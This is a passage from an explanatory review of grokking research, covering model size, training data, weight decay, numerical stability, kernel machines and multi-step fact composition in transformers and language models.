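One might expect grokking to begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorise its training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that it begins only in considerably larger networks. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime *p*. If a share *s* of all pairs is in the training set, memorising the answers takes

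*K* = *s* × *p*(*p* − 1) × log₂(*p* + 2) bits.

There are *p*(*p* − 1) pairs because division by zero is undefined, and *p* + 2 symbols because the network also has symbols for division and equals. For *p* = 113 and half the pairs, the training set has 6,328 examples. Each answer takes about 6.85 bits, or about 43,300 bits in total.

Song and Ye measured capacity by training networks on random data, a method that *How much do language models memorize?* introduced for language models. Each additional parameter stored about 0.785 bits. By this estimate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the 6,328 answers. Yet networks of roughly this size, and considerably larger ones, learned the task and generalised without delay.

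So Song and Ye compared two times instead. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to get 99% of unseen divisions right. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit 99% of a random dataset containing the same number of bits. For networks with *N* parameters, they fitted these formulas:

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × *p*^(−0.452) × *N*^(−1.11)

memorisation time = 2.94 × exp(15.5 × *K* / (0.785*N*))

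The fraction *K* / (0.785*N*) is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls much faster at first, because a nearly full network takes extremely long to memorise the last examples. For *p* = 113, the formulas give approximately:

| Parameters | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 220 | 3,700 |
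| 240,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 480,000 | 47 | 17 |

Memorising the training set and learning to divide take equally long in a network of about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size at which the dataset would just fit. This corresponds to the simulation by Varma and colleagues in which both circuits developed equally fast and grokking disappeared. A smaller network learns to divide before it could have memorised the training set, so there is no delay, while a larger one memorises first.

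Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the measured times crossed was very closely correlated with the size at which grokking began. However, grokking consistently began in networks smaller than the crossing predicted, typically by about 32%. This gap changed with the training settings, so the formulas have to be refitted for each new setting.

Song and Ye's results depend partly on how they measured the delay. They counted a size as grokking consistently if all ten runs had some delay, even a single epoch. For *p* = 113, networks with between about 138,000 and 155,000 parameters met this standard, although the shortest delay at each size was only two or three epochs, far shorter than the delays Power and colleagues reported. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy with dropout active, which randomly switches off part of the network. When dropout was off during the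 measurement, memorisation appeared two to fourteen times faster, which would move the crossing to smaller networks.

The number of training examples grows roughly with the square of *p*, so memorising becomes much slower for larger primes. For primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the formulas predict that the two times never cross, and that no network of any size should grok consistently. The networks still learn the task, but they generalise before they have had time to memorise.

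Song and Ye tested larger primes that they had not used to fit the formulas. They found five cases at 173, 181 and 191 in which all ten runs were delayed, but none at 193, 197 and 199. The prediction was roughly right, although individual runs could still grok. At 199, where they had fixed the 19 network sizes in advance, 30 of the 190 runs generalised late, 157 had no delay, and 3 were undecided.

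These results concern speed, since the network's size affected whether it had time to memorise before finding the general solution. The general solution was probably more efficient at every size, because the training set of 6,328 examples is well above the range in which Varma and colleagues saw ungrokking or semi-grokking on addition with a similar modulus.

### When more data slows generalisation

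According to the efficiency argument, more data makes training more likely to produce the general solution. Power and colleagues also found that more data shortens the delay before the network generalises. However, in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) describe a task on which, past some point, adding data lengthens that delay.

So and colleagues trained transformers to compare two five-letter strings by filling in a table of scores, using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to line up DNA sequences. Each inner cell depends on the two letters it compares and on three neighbouring cells. The researchers counted the training steps until the network got 98% of new tables completely right. This took the fewest steps with an intermediate number of training examples, and more with the largest training set. They found no comparable slowdown when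 the network multiplied three-digit numbers and had to give the product directly.

To see how much of this came from memorising, they added four random bits to the end of each table, which the network could only memorise. The network took longer to memorise these bits when it had more examples. But with large training sets, it learned the tables before the much shorter random endings, so it must have been relying partly on the rule even on the training data. At the training set sizes where networks first began to generalise, adding examples could even make them fit the training set faster.

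A simpler task suggested another reason for the slowdown. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the cells are random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. But a small training set will contain some accidental imbalances that give the network an approximate pattern to start from. In a larger set, these imbalances largely average out.

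So and colleagues tested this by deliberately creating an imbalance. They trained networks on rows of 20 cells in which 13 to 15 were 1. In a row with 14 ones, if a cell's left neighbour is 1, its right neighbour is also 1 in 13 cases out of 19, so guessing that the cell becomes 0 is right 68% of the time. At the larger dataset sizes, these networks learned the full rule in substantially fewer steps, even though the test rows were still evenly random. This is good evidence that partial patterns speed up learning of Rule 90. So and colleagues have not measured such patterns in the Needleman–Wunsch task, so the cause there is less certain.

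This finding doesn't conflict with the critical dataset size, because it only compares datasets that are large enough for the network to generalise. The dataset size at which the network generalises soonest can differ from the minimum it needs to generalise at all.

### How much depends on chance

Varma and colleagues needed 200 runs to find six clear cases of semi-grokking, partly because the random start affects how efficient the circuits are. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied this variation in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. He trained it on arithmetic with one-digit answers and counted a run as a success if its accuracy on held-out examples ever reached 70%. (He calls this grokking, although at this size the networks generalised only shortly after fitting their training data.)

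The success rate depended sharply on the amount of data. For (*ab* + *cd*) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, 4 of 10 runs succeeded with 2,000 examples and all 10 with 3,000. With modulus 8, all 10 succeeded with 2,000. Changing the formula to (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) made little difference. With 2,000 examples, fewer runs succeeded with the larger modulus, even though it puts slightly more information in each answer, which should make memorising more demanding and generalising easier by comparison. This suggests that the general solution also became more demanding, or slower to learn.

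The strength of weight decay mattered too. On addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. This need not contradict the ungrokking experiments, in which the strength made no difference, because Ootani's runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so a network that would have generalised later counts as a failure. At 1.0, weight decay was probably strong enough to prevent the network from learning anything useful. Varma and colleagues' prediction applies only when both circuits can still fit the training data.

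Ootani then repeated 300 of the addition runs with the same starting weights, data and order of examples, changing only the number of processor threads used. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome changed in 49 of the 300 runs, some from success to failure and others from failure to success. The total number of successes barely changed, from 74 to 81.

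A small set of runs can therefore suggest an effect that isn't there. Ootani's early results seemed to show that using a graphics processor cut the success rate from 95% to 45%. But when he compared 100 matched pairs of runs, 86 succeeded on the ordinary processor and 85 on the graphics processor.

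## Can grokking be explained without weight decay?

The network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their efficiency argument, and accept that it makes the explanation incomplete, though they don't think it makes it wrong. They suggest that gradient descent may also tend towards efficient circuits on its own, adding to the effect of weight decay. If so, removing weight decay would slow grokking but not always prevent it.

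Some theory supports this reply. Mathematicians have proved that if scaling all of a network's parameters only scales its logits, then once the network has fitted its training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy keeps increasing its margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the next-best answer, measured on the training example where that lead is smallest and corrected for the parameter norm. A large margin is much the same as high efficiency. But the result doesn't explain why a network generalises so late, which is what most rival accounts focus on.

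### Representations and starting weights

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) traces generalisation to how a network represents its inputs. Suppose a network turns each number into a vector, adds the two vectors and reads the answer from the result. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both in the training data, the simplest way to give them the same answer is to make the two vector sums equal. Enough such constraints force the vectors to be evenly spaced along a line, and the network then also gets unseen sums right.

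They used a simplified model to predict how this structure develops and how much data it needs. Varying the training settings produced four outcomes: comprehension (the network generalises as soon as it fits the data), grokking, memorisation, and confusion (the network doesn't fit the data). In transformers, the settings that led to grokking were close to those that led to memorisation. Varma and colleagues object that the theory covers only ordinary addition in a very limited network, and that it doesn't explain semi-grokking.

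In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues shifted the emphasis to starting weights that are too large. Networks trained on arithmetic grok even from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because a weight norm suited to an unstructured representation is too large for a structured one, so the weights still have to shrink.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that if scaling all the parameters only scales the logits, the highest logit stays the highest, so a network can be rescaled to any norm without changing its answers. The norm alone therefore can't determine accuracy. Miller and colleagues also think it is too strict to require good solutions to lie in a spherical shell around zero.

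### From fixed features to learned ones

Large starting weights also let a network fit its data while barely changing its features. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *w* and outputs *w*². If *w* starts at 10, raising the output by 1 takes *w* to about 10.05, and the output's sensitivity to *w*, which is 2*w*, changes by only 0.5%. If *w* starts at 0.1, the same increase takes *w* to about 1, and the sensitivity grows about tenfold.

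Researchers call training lazy when these sensitivities hardly change and rich when they change a lot. A lazy network behaves like a linear model,

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where *w*₀ stands for the random starting parameters and the gradient ∇*f* is taken with respect to the parameters. The gradients at the start act as fixed features, and training only chooses how to weight them.

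*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a grokking network first fits its data using its initial features, which don't suit the task, and only later learns better ones. Grokking then requires enough data for the network to learn the better features, but not so much that the training and test losses fall together.

Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the function ½(*β* · *x*)², where *β* is a fixed direction not given to the network. Each neuron applies *h* + (*ε*/2)*h*² to its input, so when *ε* is small, the starting features are almost linear and of little use for computing a square. If each input has *D* numbers, a lazy network needs on the order of *D*² examples, whereas a network that learns features can learn from far fewer. When the number of examples was between these two amounts, the test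 loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function, then fell as the neurons aligned with *β*. Networks with less suitable starting features could end with a lower test loss than those with more suitable ones, because they had to learn better features.

Kumar and colleagues observed grokking under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the parameter norm rose during training. The same was true when a network with 100 hidden neurons grokked addition modulo 23. These runs are counterexamples to any account of grokking in which the norm has to fall.

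To separate the effect of laziness from that of weight size, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes can fit the data, so training becomes lazier without changing the starting weights. As they lowered the constant, the delay shrank and then disappeared, both on the handwritten digits from *Omnigrok* and in Nanda and colleagues' addition transformer. This is good evidence that laziness controls the delay, and that large starting weights matter mainly because they make training lazy. It doesn't show that the transformer could do without weight decay, because the experiment copied a set-up that includes it. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation, avoidable by starting in the rich regime.

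Lyu and colleagues proved that the change from lazy to rich training can be very sharp, but their proof assumes a small amount of weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are *s* times a standard size and weight decay has strength *λ*. The weights shrink roughly in proportion to *s* × e^(−*λt*), while their direction hardly changes. The network stays lazy until this factor is close to 1, at about

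*t* = (ln *s*)/*λ*.

Raising *s* from 10 to 100 therefore doubles the wait. Soon after this wait, the network moves towards a solution with a large margin. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a smaller norm while still fitting the data.

Lyu and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay. It still generalised perfectly in the end, but without a sharp jump. Weight decay may therefore explain the suddenness of grokking better than it explains why networks generalise at all.

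They also constructed a task in which the lazy solution generalises and the large-margin solution does not. The network reached perfect accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy suddenly dropped, which they call misgrokking. This shows that training moves to the later solution for reasons other than how well it generalises, so whether the move helps depends on the task.

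### Unstable training and rounding errors

In 2022, Thilak and colleagues linked grokking to an instability they called the slingshot mechanism, which occurs in adaptive optimisers (those that adjust the size of each parameter's steps during training). According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a spike accompanies a period of growth in the norm of the last layer's weights, which then levels off. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that sudden improvements in generalisation accompany these unstable periods, but describes the causal link between the weight norm and the delay in generalisation as unclear.

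Slingshots are most plausible as a cause in runs without weight decay, where something other than weight decay has to move the network away from its first solution. They can't be necessary for grokking, because Kumar and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent, which isn't adaptive, and most of Varma and colleagues' runs had no slingshots.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why networks without weight decay sometimes generalise and sometimes never do. Computers usually store a network's numbers with 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. In the softmax sum, the right answer contributes 1, and a wrong answer whose logit is *g* lower contributes e^(−*g*). When every wrong answer's logit is more than about 16 lower, the computer rounds their contributions away.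 The loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit no longer produces a training signal. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 53 binary digits, it happens at a gap of about 36.

Networks get into this state by scaling up their logits once they answer every training example correctly. Prieto and colleagues found that updates to the output layer became closely aligned with the direction that scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

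In networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, test accuracy began to rise when there was enough data, then stopped rising when softmax collapse set in. The collapse happened later at the higher numerical precision. With less data, it happened before test accuracy improved at all. Setting the right answers' training signal to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way.

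They then replaced the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows much more slowly, *x* + 1 for positive *x* and 1/(1 − *x*) for negative *x*. The networks now grokked without regularisation on datasets where they had previously failed to generalise, even though their weight norm rose substantially. This is strong evidence that rounding errors, rather than the lack of weight decay itself, had prevented those networks from generalising.

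The change in the softmax didn't remove the delay. For that, Prieto and colleagues changed the updates. If *θ* is the list of all parameters and *g* is now the gradient, they used only

*g* − (*θ* · *g* / *θ* · *θ*) *θ*,

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the current parameters. A transformer trained in this way on subtraction modulo 113 got all the unseen answers right within 400 steps, without overfitting first.

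On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling of the logits. Squared error, which Kumar and colleagues used, also limits the scaling, because the loss increases if an output overshoots its target. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in such settings without regularisation, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

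Their results also fit the efficiency argument. Small steps at right angles to the parameter vector hardly change its norm, so the network can lower its loss only by getting better logits from roughly the same norm. This favours efficiency even without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues explain what delays or stops this improvement, but not why it leads to a general solution instead of a better way of memorising.

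### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking with a kernel machine. This method compares a new input with every training example and predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and learns no features, so they repeated three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data exactly.
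2. Find the input directions that affect its predictions most, by computing the matrix *G* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *J*ⱼ*J*ⱼᵀ. Here *J*ⱼ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to training input *j*, and *n* is the number of training examples.
3. Use the square root of *G* to give those directions more influence on the similarity measure, then start again.

The training loss was zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, the test loss and accuracy stayed roughly constant for the first eight rounds, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100%.

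During those eight rounds, the matrix steadily developed diagonal stripes, with each row repeating the previous one shifted by one place. Striped matrices are closely related to the waves in the trigonometric algorithm, and Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices can carry out the same calculation. Even a random striped matrix let an ordinary kernel machine generalise. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table also reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs when their inputs were first multiplied by such a matrix, but without it they had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

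This experiment rules out several accounts as general explanations of grokking, because the kernel machine grokked without weight decay, competing neural circuits, an optimiser that could become unstable, or softmax. It also had no lazy phase, since its features improved from the beginning. Mallinar and colleagues saw little sign of a lazy phase in their neural networks too, where most measures of feature learning began to improve early.

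It doesn't rule out these accounts for neural networks, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Miller and colleagues had made a similar point about Gaussian processes, arguing that no existing theory could explain grokking there. The kernel machine also has some preference for small solutions, since it returns the function with the smallest norm, as defined by its kernel, among those that the kernel allows and that fit the data exactly.

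In neural networks, Mallinar and colleagues used a different penalty instead of weight decay. It penalised the sum of the diagonal entries of *G*, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the input. Networks trained with this penalty grokked in cases where networks without regularisation generalised poorly. This supports Varma and colleagues' suggestion that other pressures can replace weight decay.

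### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives a different reason for preferring one solution to another, which is that more of the parameter settings near it work about as well. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent *λ* (unrelated to the weight decay strength above) is called the local learning coefficient. When *ε* is small, a solution with a lower coefficient has a larger volume of these settings around it.

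For example, if the loss is *w*², it stays below 0.0001 on an interval 0.02 wide, and the coefficient is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide and the coefficient is ¼. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. The coefficient therefore measures roughly how many parameters must be set precisely for a solution.

The theory is about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting. With *n* training examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

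*nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *L* is the average loss at the best point in the region. If a memorising solution and a general one fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient wins. A lookup table has to set more parameters precisely for every example it stores, so its coefficient should rise with the size of the training set, while that of an addition circuit need not. The theory could therefore lead to a critical dataset size much like the one in the efficiency argument, but without weight decay.

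In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on the toy model of superposition. The model forms polygons with different losses and coefficients. As the number of examples grew, Bayesian learning moved from polygons with high loss and a low coefficient to ones with lower loss and a higher coefficient. Gradient descent moved in the same direction as training went on.

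This supports using the coefficient to describe stages of training, but it's only indirect evidence about grokking, where the change should go the other way, from a complicated solution to a simpler one with a similar training loss. The theory is also better at explaining why learning would favour the simpler solution than why that solution appears late. Bayesian learning takes every parameter setting into account, while gradient descent follows a single path and may take a very long time to reach the roomier region, or never reach it.

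### Which accounts can be true together?

Several of these accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of grokking. Laziness and logit scaling can explain why a network keeps a solution that generalises poorly for so long, while efficiency, margin and volume can explain why a better one replaces it. Lyu and colleagues' proof combines a lazy start with a later pressure towards a large margin. Varma and colleagues also accept that large starting weights can cause slow learning, though they expect a different cause in arithmetic tasks.

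Other claims conflict. A falling norm can't be necessary for grokking if networks also grok while their norm rises. The lazy account is also hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' observation that the addition circuit forms over thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps. Both can be right only if the lazy phase ends long before the jump, perhaps when the network has finished memorising. Laziness would then explain only the early part of the delay.

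A useful test would be to repeat the ungrokking experiment without weight decay, using Prieto and colleagues' right-angled updates. If training favours efficient circuits even then, the network should go back to memorising. If grokking is only the replacement of unsuitable starting features, the network should keep adding correctly, because its features already suit the task.

A return to memorising would also fit the volume account. To distinguish the volume and efficiency accounts, the researchers could vary the randomness in training by changing how many examples the network sees at each step. A preference for larger-volume solutions plausibly depends on random movement between solutions, while a preference for efficient ones should remain even when the network trains on all the examples at every step. Each condition would need many runs, since Ootani found that rounding errors alone changed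 the outcome in about one run in six.

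## When does a circuit that generalises still fail on new kinds of input?

Most of the experiments so far tested networks only in-distribution. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on two tasks and also tested them out-of-distribution. The networks grokked both tasks, but only one solution worked on the new kind of input.

### Combining facts and comparing them

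For the first task, Wang and colleagues invented a world of 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which gives 40,000 single facts. They used arbitrary symbols, but two of the facts could be read as "Ana's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's birthplace is Oslo". Together, these imply the two-step fact that the birthplace of Ana's teacher is Oslo. Ben is the bridge between the two single facts. The network has to give the birthplace of Ana's teacher without first writing down Ben's name, which the question doesn't mention.

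Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 single facts, but reserved 2,000 of them from the two-step training examples. In the main experiment, they combined the other 38,000 into 273,600 two-step examples. The in-distribution test used new combinations of these 38,000 facts. The out-of-distribution test used combinations of the reserved facts, which the network had learned only individually.

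The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had not exceeded 9.2% by then. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of the in-distribution questions correctly. Its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test showed no sign of improvement even after 2 million steps.

The second task was to compare two entities, for example to say whether Ana is younger than Ben, older, or the same age. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and reserved a tenth of the facts. The network again generalised long after fitting its training data, but this time it also answered questions about the reserved facts.

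How soon a network generalised in-distribution depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in the training data. At a ratio of 18, a network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no real difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the training data matters rather than the amount, contrary to the idea of a critical dataset size.

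They explain this with the efficiency argument, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure. A memorising network has to store all the single facts and all the two-step facts, which total 313,600 in the main experiment. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. A larger world with the same ratio increases both numbers by the same factor, so neither solution gains an advantage. In modular addition, only the memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, so the two findings are compatible.

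### Where the second fact has to be

To find the circuits, Wang and colleagues applied the network's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which symbol each activation most resembled. They also replaced individual activations with those from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows their results for two-step questions, using the example above. Each column is a position in the input.

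| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Ana | teacher | birthplace |
| **After layer 5** | (not used) | Ben | birthplace |
| **After layer 8** | (not used) | (not used) | Oslo |

The first five layers look up Ana's teacher, Ben, and store a representation of him at the second position. The third position still represents the relation "birthplace". The remaining layers combine the two to look up Ben's birthplace, Oslo.

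The later layers must therefore contain the fact that Ben's birthplace is Oslo. When this fact appears by itself in training, the early layers are enough to recall it. Training pushes the network to store another copy in the later layers only if the fact is the second step of some training example, and a reserved fact never is. On out-of-distribution questions, the network had the right bridge at layer 5, but its later layers didn't contain the fact needed for the second step.

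A comparison doesn't need this second copy, because the early layers look up Ana's age and Ben's age in parallel, each at its own position. The later layers then compare the two ages and choose between "younger", "older" and "the same age". The early layers also contain the reserved facts.

If this explanation is right, the result should depend on which of the two facts is reserved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They used an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a version in which the last four layers reused the parameters of the first four.

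| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from two-step examples | Familiar | Succeeds | 100% |
| Reserved | Familiar | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Familiar | Reserved | Fails | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Fails | 84% |

The ordinary transformer failed only when the second fact was a reserved one, as the explanation predicts. Zhang and colleagues also found that when the network answers a single fact, the step from layer 5 to the output is almost linear, so the later layers seem to do little more than pass on an answer already present at layer 5. When the researchers trained only these later layers on the reserved facts, using activations as input instead of symbols, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially.

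### Giving both steps the same memory

The shared layers in the table test the explanation directly, because they let the second step use facts learned for the first. Wang and colleagues had already trained a network with shared layers, and it generalised out-of-distribution, though much more slowly than in-distribution.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of sharing weights between layers from that of depth. They ran the input through a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network never answered the out-of-distribution questions correctly. With two passes it got some right, while an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, got none. The network learned sooner with more passes, taking about 7,000 epochs with two and about 2,000 with four. The network with four passes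 first memorised, then generalised in-distribution, and only then began to combine reserved facts.

But sharing layers is not always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network with shared layers on only two or four two-step sentences per single fact, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. The network never answered more than 1.2% of the out-of-distribution questions correctly.

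Zhang and Chen suspected that the bridge was reaching the second pass in the wrong form. The network learns single facts about Ben from the embedding of his symbol, but in the second pass of a two-step question, Ben is only part of a hidden activation. They therefore built networks that convert the first pass's result back into an embedding. Two of the three designs answered nearly all the out-of-distribution questions correctly. When they removed the conversion from one of these two and passed on the activation directly, accuracy dropped to 3% or less, although the first pass still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions.

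As in most studies of this task, these networks learned to predict only the final answer of each sentence, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained their best design the way language models are trained, its accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions rose to an average peak of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end of training. The network still recalled every fact and usually found the right bridge, so the damage was in the second step of combining the facts. Zhang and Chen traced part of the problem to training the network to predict the other words in the two-step sentences, but could not explain how this damages the second step.

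Changing the training data can also solve the problem. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used an ordinary transformer without shared layers, but showed it two versions of each individual fact. The second version included a filler symbol that moved the relation to the second relation's position in a two-step question. The network eventually answered all the out-of-distribution questions, though it had never seen any of the reserved facts in a two-step example.

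This worked only if the familiar facts also appeared in the new format. The network failed when only the reserved facts did, possibly because its early layers can recall a fact in either position, so position alone doesn't force it to store a copy in its later layers. The familiar facts may lead it to do so because it also uses them in two-step questions. The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can combine reserved facts, but the main experiment used a world of only 200 entities, and the method requires rewriting every fact in the training data.

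### Does the delay produce a new way of answering?

According to Wang and colleagues, the network first stores the answers to two-step questions and then gradually builds the circuit that replaces them. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They claim that networks answer in-distribution questions by the same path before and after grokking, and that the delay is the time the network needs to connect more facts to this path.

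He and colleagues used transformers with shared layers and checked whether the bridge was readable in the middle layers. With the usual training, a network needed about a million training steps to answer the out-of-distribution questions reliably. They trained another network on extra two-step examples in which each reserved fact appeared once as the first step and once as the second, always paired with a familiar fact. This network needed only 300,000 training steps, and the bridge was readable whenever it answered correctly. They conclude that long training is unnecessary if there are enough two-step examples. This is useful advice, but the extra examples also make the test easier, because the reserved facts have already appeared in two-step examples during training.

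A third network was trained on extra examples that used the reserved facts only as the second step. Accuracy again rose late, so the curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the bridge could not be read from the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake" grokking.

They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new single facts. If a new fact was the first step of a question, the network with the proper circuit could often combine it with an old fact immediately. If the new fact was the second step, the network found the bridge but needed another long period of training or many more examples to find the answer. This is surprising because the network shares its layers, so both steps use the same stored facts. The result fits Zhang and Chen's finding that the form in which the bridge arrives also matters. The network that had "fake" grokked learned the new facts but couldn't combine them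 with old ones.

The two papers agree that the second step is the difficult one, and that a network with this circuit cannot automatically apply it to every fact it knows. They disagree about whether the network develops a new way of answering during the delay or extends an existing one to more facts. They disagree partly because Wang and colleagues mainly describe how an ordinary transformer comes to answer in-distribution questions, while He and colleagues follow out-of-distribution questions in transformers with shared layers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to ordinary transformers.

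Their methods also differ, which matters because being able to read the bridge from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. In Wang and colleagues' network, the bridge was readable at layer 5 before the network generalised, but replacing that activation at that stage rarely changed the answer. Its influence grew during the delay. This is better evidence for a change of mechanism than He and colleagues' evidence against one. Replacing the bridge in early versions of He and colleagues' networks would show whether the same change happens in them.

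### Models trained on text

In 2024, Wang and colleagues also compared a small grokked transformer with two language models, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a harder comparison task. The transformer scored 99.3%, while the best language model result was 37.3%. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The result is weak evidence about current models because the ones tested are old. The small network also had a large advantage, since it had trained extensively on the facts in question, whereas the language models had to find them among thousands in a prompt.

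A more useful test is whether the same failures appear in networks trained on text. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only one two-step fact for every two single facts, so they used a language model to generate more of both. This raised the ratio of two-step to single facts to 8 for comparison questions and 6.25 for composition questions. They then trained a small transformer from scratch.

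| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | 100% | 96% |
| **Composition** | 93% | 7% |

Abramov and colleagues report accuracies of up to 95–100% in their abstract, but out-of-distribution accuracy was that high only for comparison. Raising the ratio did not solve out-of-distribution composition, which is what Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The comparison task was also fairly narrow, with questions such as whether two places are in the same country. The reported results are the best of three runs.

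In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) had more control over the text because they wrote it themselves. They trained models with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. When the training text had no two-step sentences, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of questions like "When was Ana's friend born?".

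The researchers then added two-step statements about one group of people and fine-tuned the models on questions about most of that group. Accuracy was as high as 76% on questions about the rest of the group, but it stayed at 1–2% for people who had never appeared in a two-step statement, whichever of the nine formats the researchers used. Statements that named the friend did not help by themselves, while those that left the name out raised accuracy for people in the first group to 54%.

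Even the 76% may include some recall, because the models had already trained on two-step statements about these people. The experiment also can't show which step failed for the other people, since their friends and enemies had never appeared in two-step statements either. But it shows that the failure isn't limited to arbitrary symbols. Larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

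Shared layers helped with text too. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with shared layers on natural-language questions from the database Wikidata5M. It answered 79% correctly when only the second fact was reserved and 66% when both were.

Existing language models also show evidence of the same bottleneck. According to Venuto and Venuto, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that these models identify the bridge in their early layers and carry out the second step only later. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answers to up to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong. We would expect this if the early layers contain the second fact and the bridge normally arrives too late for the model to use that fact.

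Language models don't always fail at this. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B scored well on two-step puzzles after 20 examples in the prompt, and there was evidence that it identified a bridge first. The puzzles used facts about the world, which may have appeared in many combinations in the model's training data, so its success doesn't contradict Karmim and colleagues' results. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate step. Once it has written "Ben", it only has to recall one fact about him.

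Missing copies of facts can't be the only difficulty, because models also struggle when the prompt contains both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to combine a birth year with the information that two people were born in the same year. They got about 50% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, report that language models tend to guess when a prompt contains distracting statements. A three-layer transformer trained on such prompts also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

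### Longer inputs and longer chains

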